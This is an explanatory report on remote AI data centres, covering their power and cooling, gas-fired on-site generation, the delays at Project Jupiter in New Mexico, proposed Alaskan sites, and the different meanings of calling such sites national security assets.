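# Remote AI data centres as national security assets: siting, power supply and security

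## What is a remote-site AI data centre, and why is it called a national security asset?

A data centre is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. In an AI data centre, most of those computers have specialised chips for producing and running artificial intelligence models. Some developers now want to build these centres at remote sites, which are far from large cities and chosen mainly for fuel, land and speed of construction. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is backing two of these proposals, the Stratos project in Utah and Wonder Valley in Alberta. Developers, officials and defence scholars often call data centres of this size national security assets, though they do not all mean the same thing.

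### What the buildings contain

The basic unit of a data centre is the server, a computer without a screen or keyboard. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. A switch in each rack links the servers to one another and to the network outside the rack. Ordinary servers run on general-purpose processors, while AI servers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many simple calculations at the same time.

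The rest of the building exists to keep the racks running. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, describes how a data centre gets and uses its electricity. The power comes from the public grid or on-site generators. A substation lowers the voltage, and a central distributor then sends the power around the building. If the supply fails, batteries take over for the first few minutes and diesel generators after that. Between 70 and 90 percent of the power reaches the computers, and most of the rest runs the cooling. Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, so a site needs more cooling as its chips use more power.

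People in the field call the processing power of all these chips *compute*. They measure it in chips, in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in megawatts. They usually compare sites by megawatts, because operators rarely publish their hardware's performance. This comparison is rough because each new generation of chips does more with the same power. One megawatt (MW) supplies about 1,000 American households, and a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

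AI data centres differ from ordinary ones first in how much power each rack draws. A rack of general-purpose processors draws five to fifteen kilowatts, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point about data centres as wartime targets. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives figures for racks of Nvidia's AI chips. A rack of the 2020 generation holds 32 chips and draws about 13 kilowatts. A Blackwell rack holds 72 chips and draws 130 kilowatts, and the announced Rubin design reaches 600.

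Whole sites have grown too. According to the IEA, traditional data centres use 10 to 25 MW, and large AI centres can exceed 100 MW. The agency's 2026 report examines 21 big American AI sites with planned capacities between 600 MW and 5 GW. If a 1 GW campus uses a sixth of its power for cooling and electrical losses, which is good current practice, the rest could supply about 6,400 Blackwell racks, or some 460,000 chips.

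Operators pack the chips in a cluster tightly because the chips work as one machine. They exchange results constantly, and short connections save time and energy. Thousands of chips therefore also speed up and pause together. The IEA cites swings in power demand of tens of megawatts in less than a second, and operators need capacitors and batteries to protect their equipment and the local grid from these swings.

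### Training and inference

These chips do two kinds of work. *Training* produces a model. The chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjust billions of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model performs well. Once training ends, the weights are in effect the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without paying to train it. *Inference* is running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

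Training can happen almost anywhere. No user is waiting for a response, so latency (the delay on the line between the site and the outside world) makes no difference. The Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) also concludes that companies can train models in remote places, far from the people who will use them. Training does need fast connections inside the site, and a company that splits one training run across several sites also needs high-capacity lines between them.

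Inference is less simple. Someone talking to a voice assistant notices a pause of half a second. Someone who has asked for a long research report does not, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of distributed computing for AI, puts the tolerable wait for such jobs at up to 30 minutes. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, turn this difference into a formula. They assume that a request first reaches a service computer near the user, which passes it on to the chips, wherever those are. The total delay is then

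*c* + *m* × *s* + *q* + *r*

where *c* is the delay between the user and the service computer, *s* is the delay between the service computer and the chips, *m* is the number of exchanges between those two, *q* is the time the request spends in a queue, and *r* is the time the model takes to run. A distant site is acceptable if the total stays within what the user will tolerate. Distance enters mainly through *s*, and the number of exchanges multiplies it. Suppose a remote site adds 50 milliseconds per exchange. A single question and answer takes 50 milliseconds longer, which nobody will notice. A task with a hundred exchanges takes five seconds longer. That would ruin a conversation and hardly matter for a job that runs for an hour.

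Some inference is also tied to a place for two other reasons. During a long conversation, the chips keep intermediate results in memory, which have to be computed again if the work moves to another site. Laws may also forbid moving certain data out of a country or region. Luo and Yang's simulation therefore sorts the work into layers. Some stays close to users, some stays within their region, and the tasks that can wait longest go wherever energy is cheap or clean. They did not calibrate the simulation on real traffic, so it shows the mechanism but not how much work falls into each layer.

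Measurements suggest that distance affects response times less than one might expect. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, sent short requests from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to a small language model running in six, and timed how long the first fragment of an answer took to come back. They collected over 900,000 samples during three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026. Typical response times rose with distance. But for requests from three busy regions, including northern Virginia, the time within which 95 percent of answers had begun was shortest when the request went to another continent, apparently because queues at the nearby data centre added more delay than the trip across an ocean. Martin and Dogar inferred the queues, since they could not see inside Amazon's system, but connection times held steady in the second round, which supports that explanation. Amazon's regions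 also have excellent network links, which a new site in a desert or a forest would first have to acquire.

So the common rule that training can be remote and inference cannot is too simple. The distinction still matters commercially, because the IEA finds that inference already accounts for the larger share of AI's energy use. A remote site that could serve only training would miss the larger part of the market. The only other use for hardware built for training is inference, so the site's owner has a strong reason to look for inference work that can tolerate delay.

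### From city clusters to gas fields

Most data centres were built near large cities, where the users and the main internet junctions are. The main example is northern Virginia, outside Washington, which the IEA describes as the most significant area for data centre development in the world. KSL's *Utah's Stratos project draws warnings from Virginia's 'Data Center Alley'* reports that residents of Loudoun County, the centre of this cluster, have been warning Utahns about what may be coming. Clusters like this attract more data centres. Practically every project now planned in northern Virginia is inside or right beside the existing cluster, because the communications lines are already there.

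Developers of the newer proposals start with the fuel supply. They want *on-site power*, also called behind-the-meter power, which is generation built for one data centre and independent of the public grid. The law firm Troutman (2026) calls a site with no grid connection "off-grid" or "island-moded". S&P Global found that more than 80 percent of announced on-site generation would burn gas. Some developers seek *stranded gas*, natural gas that lacks enough pipeline capacity to reach buyers. Wonder Valley is the clearest example. According to Data Center Frontier's *Wonder Valley and the Great AI Pivot*, O'Leary presented it as a 7,000-acre computing park, entirely off the grid, running on Alberta's stranded gas and with all the water, land and fibre it needs. The Utah land already has a gas pipeline running through it.

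These are plans, and most of the large AI sites that companies are building differ from them. Of the 21 American sites in the IEA's study, 19 lie within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of American projects with their own gas-fired power had begun clearing land or building.

### Three claims inside one phrase

Even careful writers use the term "national security asset" loosely. *Data Centers*, a University of Georgia policy paper (Livio, Gattie and colleagues, 2025), gives two quite different reasons for using it. One is a worry about supply, because data centres need minerals that come from only a few regions of the world. The other concerns national power, because data centres make possible the advanced models on which wealth, cyber capability and military technology increasingly depend. What people say about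 the sites themselves can be sorted into three claims.

The *capability claim* is that a site produces military or economic strength. Officials make the broadest version of it. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* tells the American public that whichever nation leads in AI will control technology, economic development and military power. Developers apply the claim to particular sites. O'Leary suggested in a television interview that the Pentagon was a possible customer for the Utah site. On Point replayed the interview in its public radio broadcast *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. In the same programme, the director of the state agency behind the project said that an Air Force official had asked for such a site as "a national security imperative".

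All of them have something to gain from the label. The Department of Energy is promoting its own programme, and the Utah agency exists to bring development to the state. AI companies want land and permits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has urged the US government to lease federal land for data centres, speed up environmental reviews and, if necessary, require grid connections for projects critical to national security. O'Leary also uses the label against local opponents. He told an interviewer that China was the only adversary that would want to stop America from building compute, and claimed without evidence that more than 90 percent of the protesters were paid, as Fortune (2026) reported.

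None of this makes the capability claim false. But AI can matter to national power without a particular site mattering to it, and people with a site to build tend to overlook the difference. The capability claim can also hold for a site where the other claims fail. If a campus that only trains next year's model burned down, its owner would lose a great deal of money and the country might lose some months of progress, but no bank or hospital would stop working, because the models already in use run elsewhere.

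The *dependence claim* is that a country relies on a site so heavily that losing it would hurt the country. Mostly defence scholars make this claim. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* starts with a fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia that disrupted banking, logistics and government operations on October 20, 2025. It notes that the Pentagon's networks use the same commercial servers and power supplies as industry, and recommends that Washington designate certain clusters as "National Compute Nodes", with physical defences comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases. Vogt and Kollars, writing after Iranian strikes had hit data centres in the Gulf, worry that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses.

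These scholars are not selling data centres, but they write for defence planners and have a professional interest in finding things that need defending. The Virginia outage is good evidence for their main point, that many services can fail together when one place fails. It shows little about copper, transformers or rare earths, which take up most of the institute's essay, because a shortage of materials did not cause the outage.

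The same outage shows that people can depend on a data centre whether or not it has any special capability. Ordinary cloud computing failed, and the harm to banks and government offices would have been just as great if the building had held no AI chips. Most proposed remote sites would have the special capability, but nobody depends on them yet because they do not exist.

The last claim, the *secrets claim*, is that a site holds something worth stealing. The most obvious example is unreleased model weights, since a thief would get the result of the training without paying for it. Training methods and customers' data are other examples. Developers hint at this claim more often than they state it. O'Leary promised that the Utah campus would be "a very secure site", which may reassure a military customer but doesn't specify what the fences would protect. Pilz and Heim give more everyday reasons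 for the fences, cameras and guards at large data centres: the hardware is expensive, customers expect constant service, and losing data is very expensive. They also count a remote location among the usual security measures. The company that owns the weights has the most direct interest in this claim, because it bears the loss if they leak.

A data centre's size has little to do with whether it holds model weights worth stealing. A small inference site running an unreleased model could burn down without anyone outside the company noticing, provided that copies of the weights survived elsewhere, but a theft from the same site could give a rival the whole model. A gigawatt campus that ran only models whose weights anyone can download would have plenty of capability but no secret weights to steal.

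The claims also call for different policies, two of which conflict. A government concerned about capability will want more sites quickly, while one concerned about dependence will want spare capacity in other places. Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data into cloud systems when Russian missiles struck its command infrastructure, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute credits that move with keeping operations going. But every additional site that can take over running a secret model needs its own copy of the weights, which must also be guarded.

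## Why do developers build beside gas fields and pipelines?

Developers build near gas so they can generate their own electricity, which they expect to do years before a utility could connect them to the grid. Gas is also cheap in places that produce more of it than they can ship out. For most large AI sites, the time saved is worth far more than the cheap fuel, but only if the gas arrives by the time the buildings are ready. At Project Jupiter, a very large campus in New Mexico, the gas has not arrived in time.

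### From the well to the chip

Raw gas comes out of the ground mixed with water, heavier hydrocarbons and impurities. A processing plant removes these, and compressors push the gas along a main pipeline. A branch line, called a lateral, carries it the last few miles to the site, where generators burn it to make electricity for the chips. A developer who builds on a gas field can do without the main pipeline, and one who builds beside an existing pipeline needs only the lateral, as on the Stratos land in Utah.

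The generators may be turbines, engines or fuel cells. A *gas turbine* burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive a generator. Large plants often use the leftover heat to boil water for a steam turbine, which generates about 50% more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. *Reciprocating engines* have pistons, like a truck engine. Each one is small, so a developer can install many and start the first ones before the rest arrive. *Fuel cells* make electricity through a chemical reaction without a flame. Like turbines and engines, they emit carbon dioxide, but they emit hardly any nitrogen oxides, which form in hot flames and damage the lungs.

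Engineers compare generators by *heat rate*, the fuel energy a plant burns per unit of electricity. Americans measure it in British thermal units (Btu), each roughly the heat of a burning match. A megawatt-hour (MWh), the output of one megawatt for one hour, contains 3.41 million Btu, so a perfect generator would have a heat rate of 3.41 million Btu per MWh. Real generators lose at least a third of the fuel's energy as heat, and usually more. A plant with a heat rate of 7 million Btu per MWh turns 49 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, which is good. A gas turbine with no steam stage typically needs 9 to 11 million.

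Large gas turbines are the most efficient and the hardest to get. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of them, and by the end of 2025 a new customer could expect to wait until about the end of the decade for one. Developers who cannot wait that long look for small turbines, engines or fuel cells. Small turbines are available sooner but burn more gas for the same electricity.

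### Getting around the grid

Data centre developers usually get power by asking the local utility for a connection. The utility checks whether its power plants and lines can handle the extra load and, if they can't, has to build more before connecting the site. A 1 GW campus needs the entire output of a large power station, whereas a 20 MW building adds relatively little load. Mayo (2025), in *North Dakota Natural Gas Can Power the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a policy brief from North Dakota State University, argues that sites as large as 1 GW will have to generate their own electricity because the existing grid does not have that much to spare.

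The brief is a pitch for bringing data centres to the state, and Mayo makes the point more strongly than his evidence supports. But waiting times elsewhere suggest that the problem is real, even for much smaller sites. *Oracle moves gas by trucks* (Stan, 2026) gives several European examples. Nscale's £2 billion project in Essex, with Microsoft as its main tenant, cannot get 90 MW in time for its planned opening in 2027. Some British projects face waits of nearly a decade. Denmark has stopped taking applications for grid connections, and Spain proposes to refuse any data centre that does not run on at least 80 percent renewable electricity in every hour.

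A developer with its own generators can avoid the queue for grid connections, but not a ban on the data centre itself. New York has adopted a one-year ban on large data centres and legislators in New Mexico have considered a similar pause, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog. On-site power may even increase local support for a ban, because the neighbours get a power station as well as a data centre.

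Leaving the grid does not require gas, either. Mayo considers only gas and nuclear power, arguing that a data centre runs day and night while wind and solar power are intermittent. He leaves out batteries, which can cover a night or a calm afternoon. A calm, cloudy week is harder to cover. A gigawatt campus uses 168,000 MWh in seven days, and enough batteries to store that would cost about $34 billion at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour. Solar panels and batteries could still replace much of the gas if the owner kept gas generators for bad weeks, but the owner would then pay for two power systems and still need the pipeline. Nuclear plants run continuously but take many years to license and build. Gas is therefore the obvious choice for developers in a hurry, which is why it dominates plans for on-site power.

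### Why North Dakota has gas to spare

Stranded gas is common in oil fields, where gas is a by-product. One example is the Bakken, an oil-bearing rock formation in western North Dakota. Mayo explains that a new well is under high pressure and yields mostly oil, but as the oil comes out, the pressure falls and the well yields more gas per barrel. Producers could burn the extra gas at the well (flaring), but environmental rules now strongly discourage this, so they have to send the gas elsewhere. If the pipelines are full, they have to pump less oil.

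Under these conditions gas can have a negative value for the company that produces it. This also happens on a larger scale in West Texas, where prices at the Waha trading hub fell below zero on many days in 2024. Producers paid others to take their gas so that they could keep selling oil.

North Dakota sent 82 percent of its gas out of the state in 2024. Mayo uses figures from the state's pipeline authority and expects the pipelines to fill up between 2027 and 2031. Area Development's *When Natural Gas Can’t Move, Compute Can* (2026) reports that Richard Garman of the state's commerce department expects 3 to 3.5 billion cubic feet of excess gas within five to seven years.

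The article gives that figure without a unit of time. A daily surplus of that size could run about 20 GW of efficient generators, while a single total could run 1 GW for about three weeks. A daily figure makes more sense, since Garman is talking about gigawatt-scale power stations. But the whole state produced only about 3.5 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, so output would have to have roughly doubled, with none of the increase able to leave the state. The figure may instead be a forecast of total production, but either way it is a weak basis for planning a power station.

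A surplus in the west of the state also does not mean that data centres will go there. Mayo's brief promotes stranded gas, but he thinks large data centres will locate only within commuting distance of good housing, while oil companies have put many of their workers in temporary accommodation. He wants a wide new pipeline to carry gas from the Bakken east to data centres around Bismarck and Fargo, because the existing line has only enough capacity for its current customers.

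Mayo also explains why nobody has built that pipeline. A pipeline company wants long-term contracts with buyers before it spends the money, but the buyers want a guarantee that the pipeline will exist before they invest in a data centre or a factory. North Dakota has a programme to break this deadlock, in which the state commits to buying the gas that a proposed pipeline would carry and transfers its contracts to customers as they appear. The programme has a $30 million line of credit, which Mayo suspects is too little for a pipeline across the state.

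He is almost certainly right. Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Approves $1.1B Boardwalk Pipe to Flow M-U Gas to Southeast* (2026) reports that Boardwalk Pipelines plans a 111-mile line across Mississippi costing $1.1 billion, or about $10 million a mile. Bismarck and Fargo alone are nearly 200 miles apart. The Mississippi project had all its federal permits by late September 2026, but the company expects the first gas in April 2028 at the earliest. Mayo allows about four years for a line across North Dakota.

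The data centres built so far in North Dakota show little about stranded gas. Applied Digital has the two largest campuses. The one at Ellendale began as a cryptocurrency mine, and the company started building a large data centre there in late 2023 and opened it in late 2025. It is now building the second campus near Fargo. Area Development cites both as evidence that the state's gas strategy is working, but they are far east of the Bakken, and the article does not claim that either generates its own power from surplus gas.

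Developers who do come for the cheap gas risk a rise in its price. Stranded gas is cheap because producers can't get it to distant buyers. When a new pipeline opens, they can, and the local price rises. Wonder Valley in Alberta faces this risk, as does any project in North Dakota. American policy is adding to it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves pipelines between states, proposed in October 2026 to make approval easier for pipelines and for projects that liquefy gas for export. Howland (2026), in *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*, quotes its chairman, Laura Swett, blaming infrastructure bottlenecks for the only remaining restriction on American gas. Easier approvals would help a data centre that needs a new lateral, but would gradually remove the discount for one that relies on stranded gas.

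### What is cheap gas worth?

Losing the discount would hurt less than one might think. Take a 1 GW site that runs all year with a heat rate of 7 million Btu per MWh. It uses 24,000 MWh a day, so it burns

24,000 × 7 million = 168 billion Btu a day.

A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so each gigawatt needs about 0.16 billion cubic feet a day. Project Jupiter's planned pipeline matches this estimate, as it would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day for a 2.5 GW campus, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026).

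The fuel cost of one MWh is the gas price multiplied by the heat rate. Suppose gas costs $1.50 per million Btu in a region with a surplus and $4.00 in a well-connected market. (The national benchmark price, at Henry Hub in Louisiana, averaged around $3.50 in 2025.) At a heat rate of 7 million Btu per MWh, the fuel for one MWh costs $10.50 in the first place and $28 in the second. A one-gigawatt plant running at full output all year produces 8.76 million MWh, so the difference of $17.50 per MWh adds up to about $153 million a year.

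The table gives the yearly fuel bill for 1 GW at these prices, with an efficient plant and with a less efficient one that a developer might be able to buy sooner. The last row uses $16.00, four times the $4.00 price, because gas delivered by truck costs roughly that much.

| Gas price per million Btu | Heat rate of 7 million | Heat rate of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $92 million | $131 million |
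| $4.00 | $245 million | $350 million |
| $16.00 | $981 million | $1,402 million |

Even free gas would save the efficient plant only $245 million a year compared with gas at $4.00.

Building the site costs far more. Jupiter's developers have talked of investing up to $165 billion, or $66 billion per gigawatt, though this is a promoter's upper figure and may well be too high. If it is right and investors need a return of 8 percent a year, a finished 1 GW site that stands idle for a year costs them $5.3 billion. A year's savings from cheap gas would then make up for only eleven days of delay.

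That comparison understates the case for cheap gas in two ways. First, the owner saves $153 million every year but bears the delay only once. At the same 8 percent, twenty years of those savings are worth about $1.5 billion today. Second, a sensible owner would not buy the chips before there was power to run them. Mayo estimates that computer hardware can easily take more than half of the budget, so suppose that only $33 billion is tied up during the wait. A year's delay then costs $2.6 billion, and twenty years of cheap gas would offset about seven months of delay.

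The gas price would matter about as much as the delay if a grid connection would arrive only six months later than on-site power, but would hardly matter if the connection would arrive several years later. These calculations leave out any profit above 8 percent, and customers who go to a competitor may not come back.

Cheap gas matters more, relative to delay, for a company that does not pay for the chips. Mayo cites a much lower cost, $10 billion for a 2 GW data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. That is $5 billion per gigawatt, or about $11,000 for each of the 460,000 chips a gigawatt can run. Such chips cost far more than that, so the figure presumably excludes most of the hardware. But many developers do own only the land, the buildings and perhaps the generators, and rent them to a tenant who brings the chips. With $5 billion invested, a year's delay costs $400 million, and the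 savings from twenty years of cheap gas would offset nearly four years of delay. A landlord whose lease makes it responsible for the fuel could reasonably choose a site for its gas price, while the tenant cares mainly about the opening date.

Oracle, one such tenant, has paid extra for trucked gas rather than wait for a pipeline. It kept a data centre project outside Salt Lake City going this way for more than a year, and trucks also supply early work at a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Stan, citing a Bloomberg article, reports an estimate by the consultancy East Daley Analytics that trucked gas costs about four times the price at a major hub, including labour, equipment and the trucks' fuel. At a hub price of $4.00, running 100 MW on trucked gas costs about $200,000 a day extra. Leaving 100 MW of finished capacity idle would cost about $1.4 million a day on Jupiter's figures,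 or half that without the chips. Trucking gas therefore makes sense at those prices, though not for a company whose main aim is cheap fuel.

For the same reason, an owner with chips to run can tolerate a higher gas price. If gas went from $4.00 to $8.00, a 1 GW site would pay another $245 million a year, which is less than 0.4 percent of what it cost to build. Losing its gas supply, for instance during a winter freeze, would be harder to tolerate. Households and factories have more reason to worry about the price, because they would be bidding for the same gas without AI revenue to pay for it. Jupiter's pipeline alone could carry about 0.4 percent of the gas that the lower 48 states produce, and 50 GW of similar sites would take about 8 percent.

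### Project Jupiter

The argument so far assumes that on-site power comes sooner. Project Jupiter shows how that assumption can fail. Two developers, Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets, plan four large data centre buildings on 1,400 acres at Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico. Oracle is to be the tenant and to run AI hardware there for OpenAI. The site is not remote, as it is just outside El Paso, Texas, but the campus depends on its own gas-fired power. Any developer who needs a new pipeline and an air permit could face similar problems.

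The gas is supposed to come through the Green Chile pipeline, a branch line that the Texas company Energy Transfer wants to build. According to Nexithon Technologies, it would be 17.77 miles long and cost about $60 million. If that figure and the project's $165 billion cost are both right, the pipeline would cost about 0.04 percent as much as the project that depends on it.

The obstacle was access to land, not money. The pipeline's route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust, and the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026 and again on July 15. She wrote that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands", called the burden on the state's water and natural resources "extreme", and objected to the emissions. Oracle had told FERC in May that "time is of the essence", but this did not sway the commissioner. Stan reports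 that in August, Energy Transfer moved the pipeline's opening from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027.

February may be too early. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that problems with the gas supply could delay the campus by a year or two, according to *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews. In October, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*, 2026).

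Oracle is now considering trucks here too (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). A contractor takes gas from a working pipeline, compresses it into a trailer, drives it for several hours and reduces the pressure at the site. Until recently, trucked gas mostly served mines, drilling rigs and other isolated industrial sites, according to 鲍's *为交付算力，甲骨文用卡车运天然气为数据中心供电*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg article. SemiAnalysis calculates that a large trailer would run 100 MW for about 40 minutes. Supplying about 4 percent of the planned campus would therefore take 36 deliveries a day, and supplying all of it would take nearly 900, or one every minute and a half. Trucks could get an early phase of Jupiter running but could not replace the pipeline.

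The developers also need an air permit for the generators that would run on the gas. They first planned to use gas turbines with diesel backup but switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells. In April 2026 their partner, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, applied for a permit to run up to 2,462 MW of the fuel cells. Nexithon Technologies reports that Oracle expects the switch to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent compared with the turbines.

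Fuel cells do much less to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Under the July plans, Project Jupiter would emit a projected 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice the annual emissions of Albuquerque, the state's largest city (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). Opponents took the permit to court, and the state's supreme court halted the process for several weeks before unanimously allowing it to resume on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

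In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that staff at the state's environment department had noticed that some pollutant concentration estimates had doubled in the latest modelling of the fuel cell plant. The next day, Oracle announced a new design. Its press release, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions by more than 3 million tons a year and says the changes respond to the department's technical questions and to public comments.

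A 35 percent cut would leave about 6.6 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Burning all the gas the pipeline could carry would produce nearly 9 million tons, so the new limit would force the plant to use roughly a quarter less gas, either by running more efficiently or by producing less electricity. If it produced less, the campus would have less power for its chips than the headline figure of 2.5 GW suggests. The percentage is also a poor guide to the concentrations that worried the department's staff, because what people near the site breathe depends on where the pollutants come out and how the wind spreads them, as well as on the yearly total.

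Project Jupiter still has no power plant. In mid-October, crews were working on the cooling equipment, but the developers had not started building the plant because they were still waiting for the permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In early November, the developers joined the state in asking to postpone the public hearing on the permit. It was the first time they had wanted to slow the process down, and the buildings they had already put up still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

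In September, Oracle sent the project's developer a *force majeure* notice, which could let it put off some of its payments if the campus misses its 2028 target. Such a notice invokes a contract clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from meeting its obligations. Oracle maintains that the project is on schedule. But according to Nexithon Technologies, the permit application gives November 2029 as the completion date for the fuel cell plant, more than three and a half years after the application was filed. Some of the cells could start earlier because they come in small units, but this is still a slow way to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Oracle has also told local commissioners that it would have to buy its electricity from the grid if the state refused the air permit.

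## How much do cold air, fibre and empty land add?

Developers in cold, empty places claim advantages beyond cheap gas. Outside air cools the computers cheaply, turbines produce more power in the cold, and few people live near enough to object. These advantages are real but small compared with the cost of an AI site, and a remote site may have to pay for fibre-optic cable that a site near a city already has. STAK Energy, an Anchorage start-up, wants to build a computing campus with up to 3 GW of gas-fired power on Alaska's North Slope, the oil-producing region on the state's Arctic coast. Its proposal is a good test of whether the advantages outweigh the added costs.

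### Getting rid of the heat

In an ordinary data centre, fans push cool air through the servers, and the air comes out warm and has to be cooled again. A chiller does this with a compressor, as a refrigerator does, and uses a lot of electricity. Cooling towers use less electricity because they evaporate water, but a large site can evaporate millions of gallons a day. In cold weather the operator can switch off the chillers and remove the heat with outside air, by blowing the air through the building or passing it over a heat exchanger.

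Air alone can't cool the densest AI racks. A Blackwell rack gives off as much heat as about 85 household fan heaters, so pumps send liquid through metal plates on the chips. The warm liquid then flows to a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, where it gives up its heat to the outside air before returning to the chips. Because the same liquid is reused, the site uses hardly any water.

Operators measure the electricity they spend on cooling and other overheads with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE):

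PUE = all the electricity the site uses ÷ the electricity its computers use

A perfect site would have a PUE of 1.0. Alaska's outgoing governor, Mike Dunleavy, told an industry conference that data centres in his state could run at about 1.15, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Alaska Pushes for Data Center Investment* (2026). Suppose a site has 1,000 MW of computers and would have a PUE of 1.30 in a warmer state. Moving it to Alaska would save

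(1.30 − 1.15) × 1,000 MW = 150 MW.

At $40 per MWh, that comes to

150 MW × 8,760 hours × $40 = $53 million a year.

This saving is 12 percent of the site's electricity bill, but the site would cost tens of billions of dollars. At the 8 percent return assumed for Project Jupiter, twenty years of the saving are worth about $516 million today. Opening the site five to ten weeks earlier would be worth as much.

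The saving matters more if the developer can't get enough generators. A 1,300 MW power plant could run 1,000 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.30 and 1,130 MW at 1.15. The extra 130 MW would supply a thousand Blackwell racks, or 72,000 chips, without another turbine.

### Warm water and the case for cold air

A dry cooler works only when the outside air is cooler than the liquid, so chips that accept warmer liquid let a site run without chillers in hotter weather. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that the company's Rubin systems could take water at 45°C and would not need chillers. A dry cooler can supply water at that temperature until the outside air reaches roughly 35 to 40°C. Most of the United States seldom gets that hot, though Phoenix would need extra cooling on summer afternoons. Older chips and some storage and network equipment still need cooler air,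 so warm sites will need some chillers for now.

Some operators already achieve a low PUE without Arctic air. Google has reported an average of about 1.09 for its own large data centres, which is better than Dunleavy's figure for Alaska. Many of these data centres are in warm states, although Google often evaporates water to keep their PUE low.

STAK Energy compares its campus with sites that are less efficient than good current practice. Its *Cumulative Impact Analysis* (2026), written to support the company's application for state land, forecasts that cooling will add 5 to 15 percent to the computers' power use, against 30 to 50 percent or more farther south. In good current practice, cooling and electrical losses together add about 20 percent. If STAK got that total down to 10 percent, it would save $35 million a year on 1,000 MW of computers compared with good practice, but it would only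 match Google's average.

The company's claim about water has the same weakness. The company expects to use at least 90 percent less water than the industry norm, and its example of the norm is a site that evaporates 3 to 5 million gallons a day. But it concedes in the same document that the largest operators have mostly moved beyond conventional evaporative cooling and are adopting liquid loops. Filling such a loop for 1 GW of computers takes about 8 million gallons, and the loop needs almost no water afterwards. The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *STAK Energy Corporation ADL 422741 Preliminary Decision* (2026) nevertheless uses the evaporative comparison and counts the saved water in favour of the lease.

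Far North Digital, which has proposed another data centre at Prudhoe Bay, expects cold air and water to cut energy consumption by 40 to 60 percent, according to *Can data centers lower Alaska's high energy costs?* (Asmus, Holdmann and Gudleifsson, 2025). If that means the whole site's electricity, it is hardly possible, because removing all the overhead would save 40 percent only at a site with a PUE of 1.67, and 60 percent only at a PUE of 2.5. Few large modern sites have a PUE anywhere near 1.67. Asmus and his co-authors think free cooling could be a key advantage for Alaska, but they put cooling at about 5 percent of a data centre's running costs.

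### More power from the same turbine

Cold air also helps the power plant. A gas turbine draws in a roughly fixed volume of air each second, and cold air is denser, so more of it goes through the machine and the turbine can burn more fuel. At constant pressure, density is inversely proportional to absolute temperature. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15°C, which is 288 kelvin. STAK gives the average temperature at its site as −11°C, or 262 kelvin, so the air there is on average

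288 ÷ 262 = 1.10

times as dense, or 10 percent denser. The compressor also needs less work to squeeze each kilogram of cold air. As a rule of thumb, a turbine's output changes by 0.5 to 0.9 percent for each degree, which would add 13 to 23 percent at −11°C. In practice the generator and the shaft limit how much of this the owner can use, and in damp, freezing weather the intake needs protection from ice.

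Computers run all year, though, so the owner has to plan for the hottest day. Summer temperatures at STAK's site rarely exceed 15°C, so the turbines could deliver their full rated output even then. On a 40°C afternoon in Texas, the same machines would lose 13 to 23 percent of that output, just when the cooling system needed the most power. A developer there would have to buy more turbines or cool the incoming air. Cooling the air is common and fairly cheap, but it often uses water. Because turbines are so scarce, needing fewer of them is probably the best argument for cold air.

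STAK's cold site would not be especially efficient, because its choice of power plant would lose more energy than the cold air would save. STAK plans to start with turbines that have no steam stage and turn only 35 to 42 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. They would burn about 50 percent more fuel than a plant with a steam stage, while the better PUE in the example above saves only 12 percent. STAK wants to avoid the delay of adding a steam stage, which would also need up to 100 million gallons of water a year.

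### What the fibre has to carry

A remote site needs fibre to bring in data and send out results and backups. During training, the operator regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's current state, so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. Most checkpoints can stay on site, but a careful owner will want some stored elsewhere.

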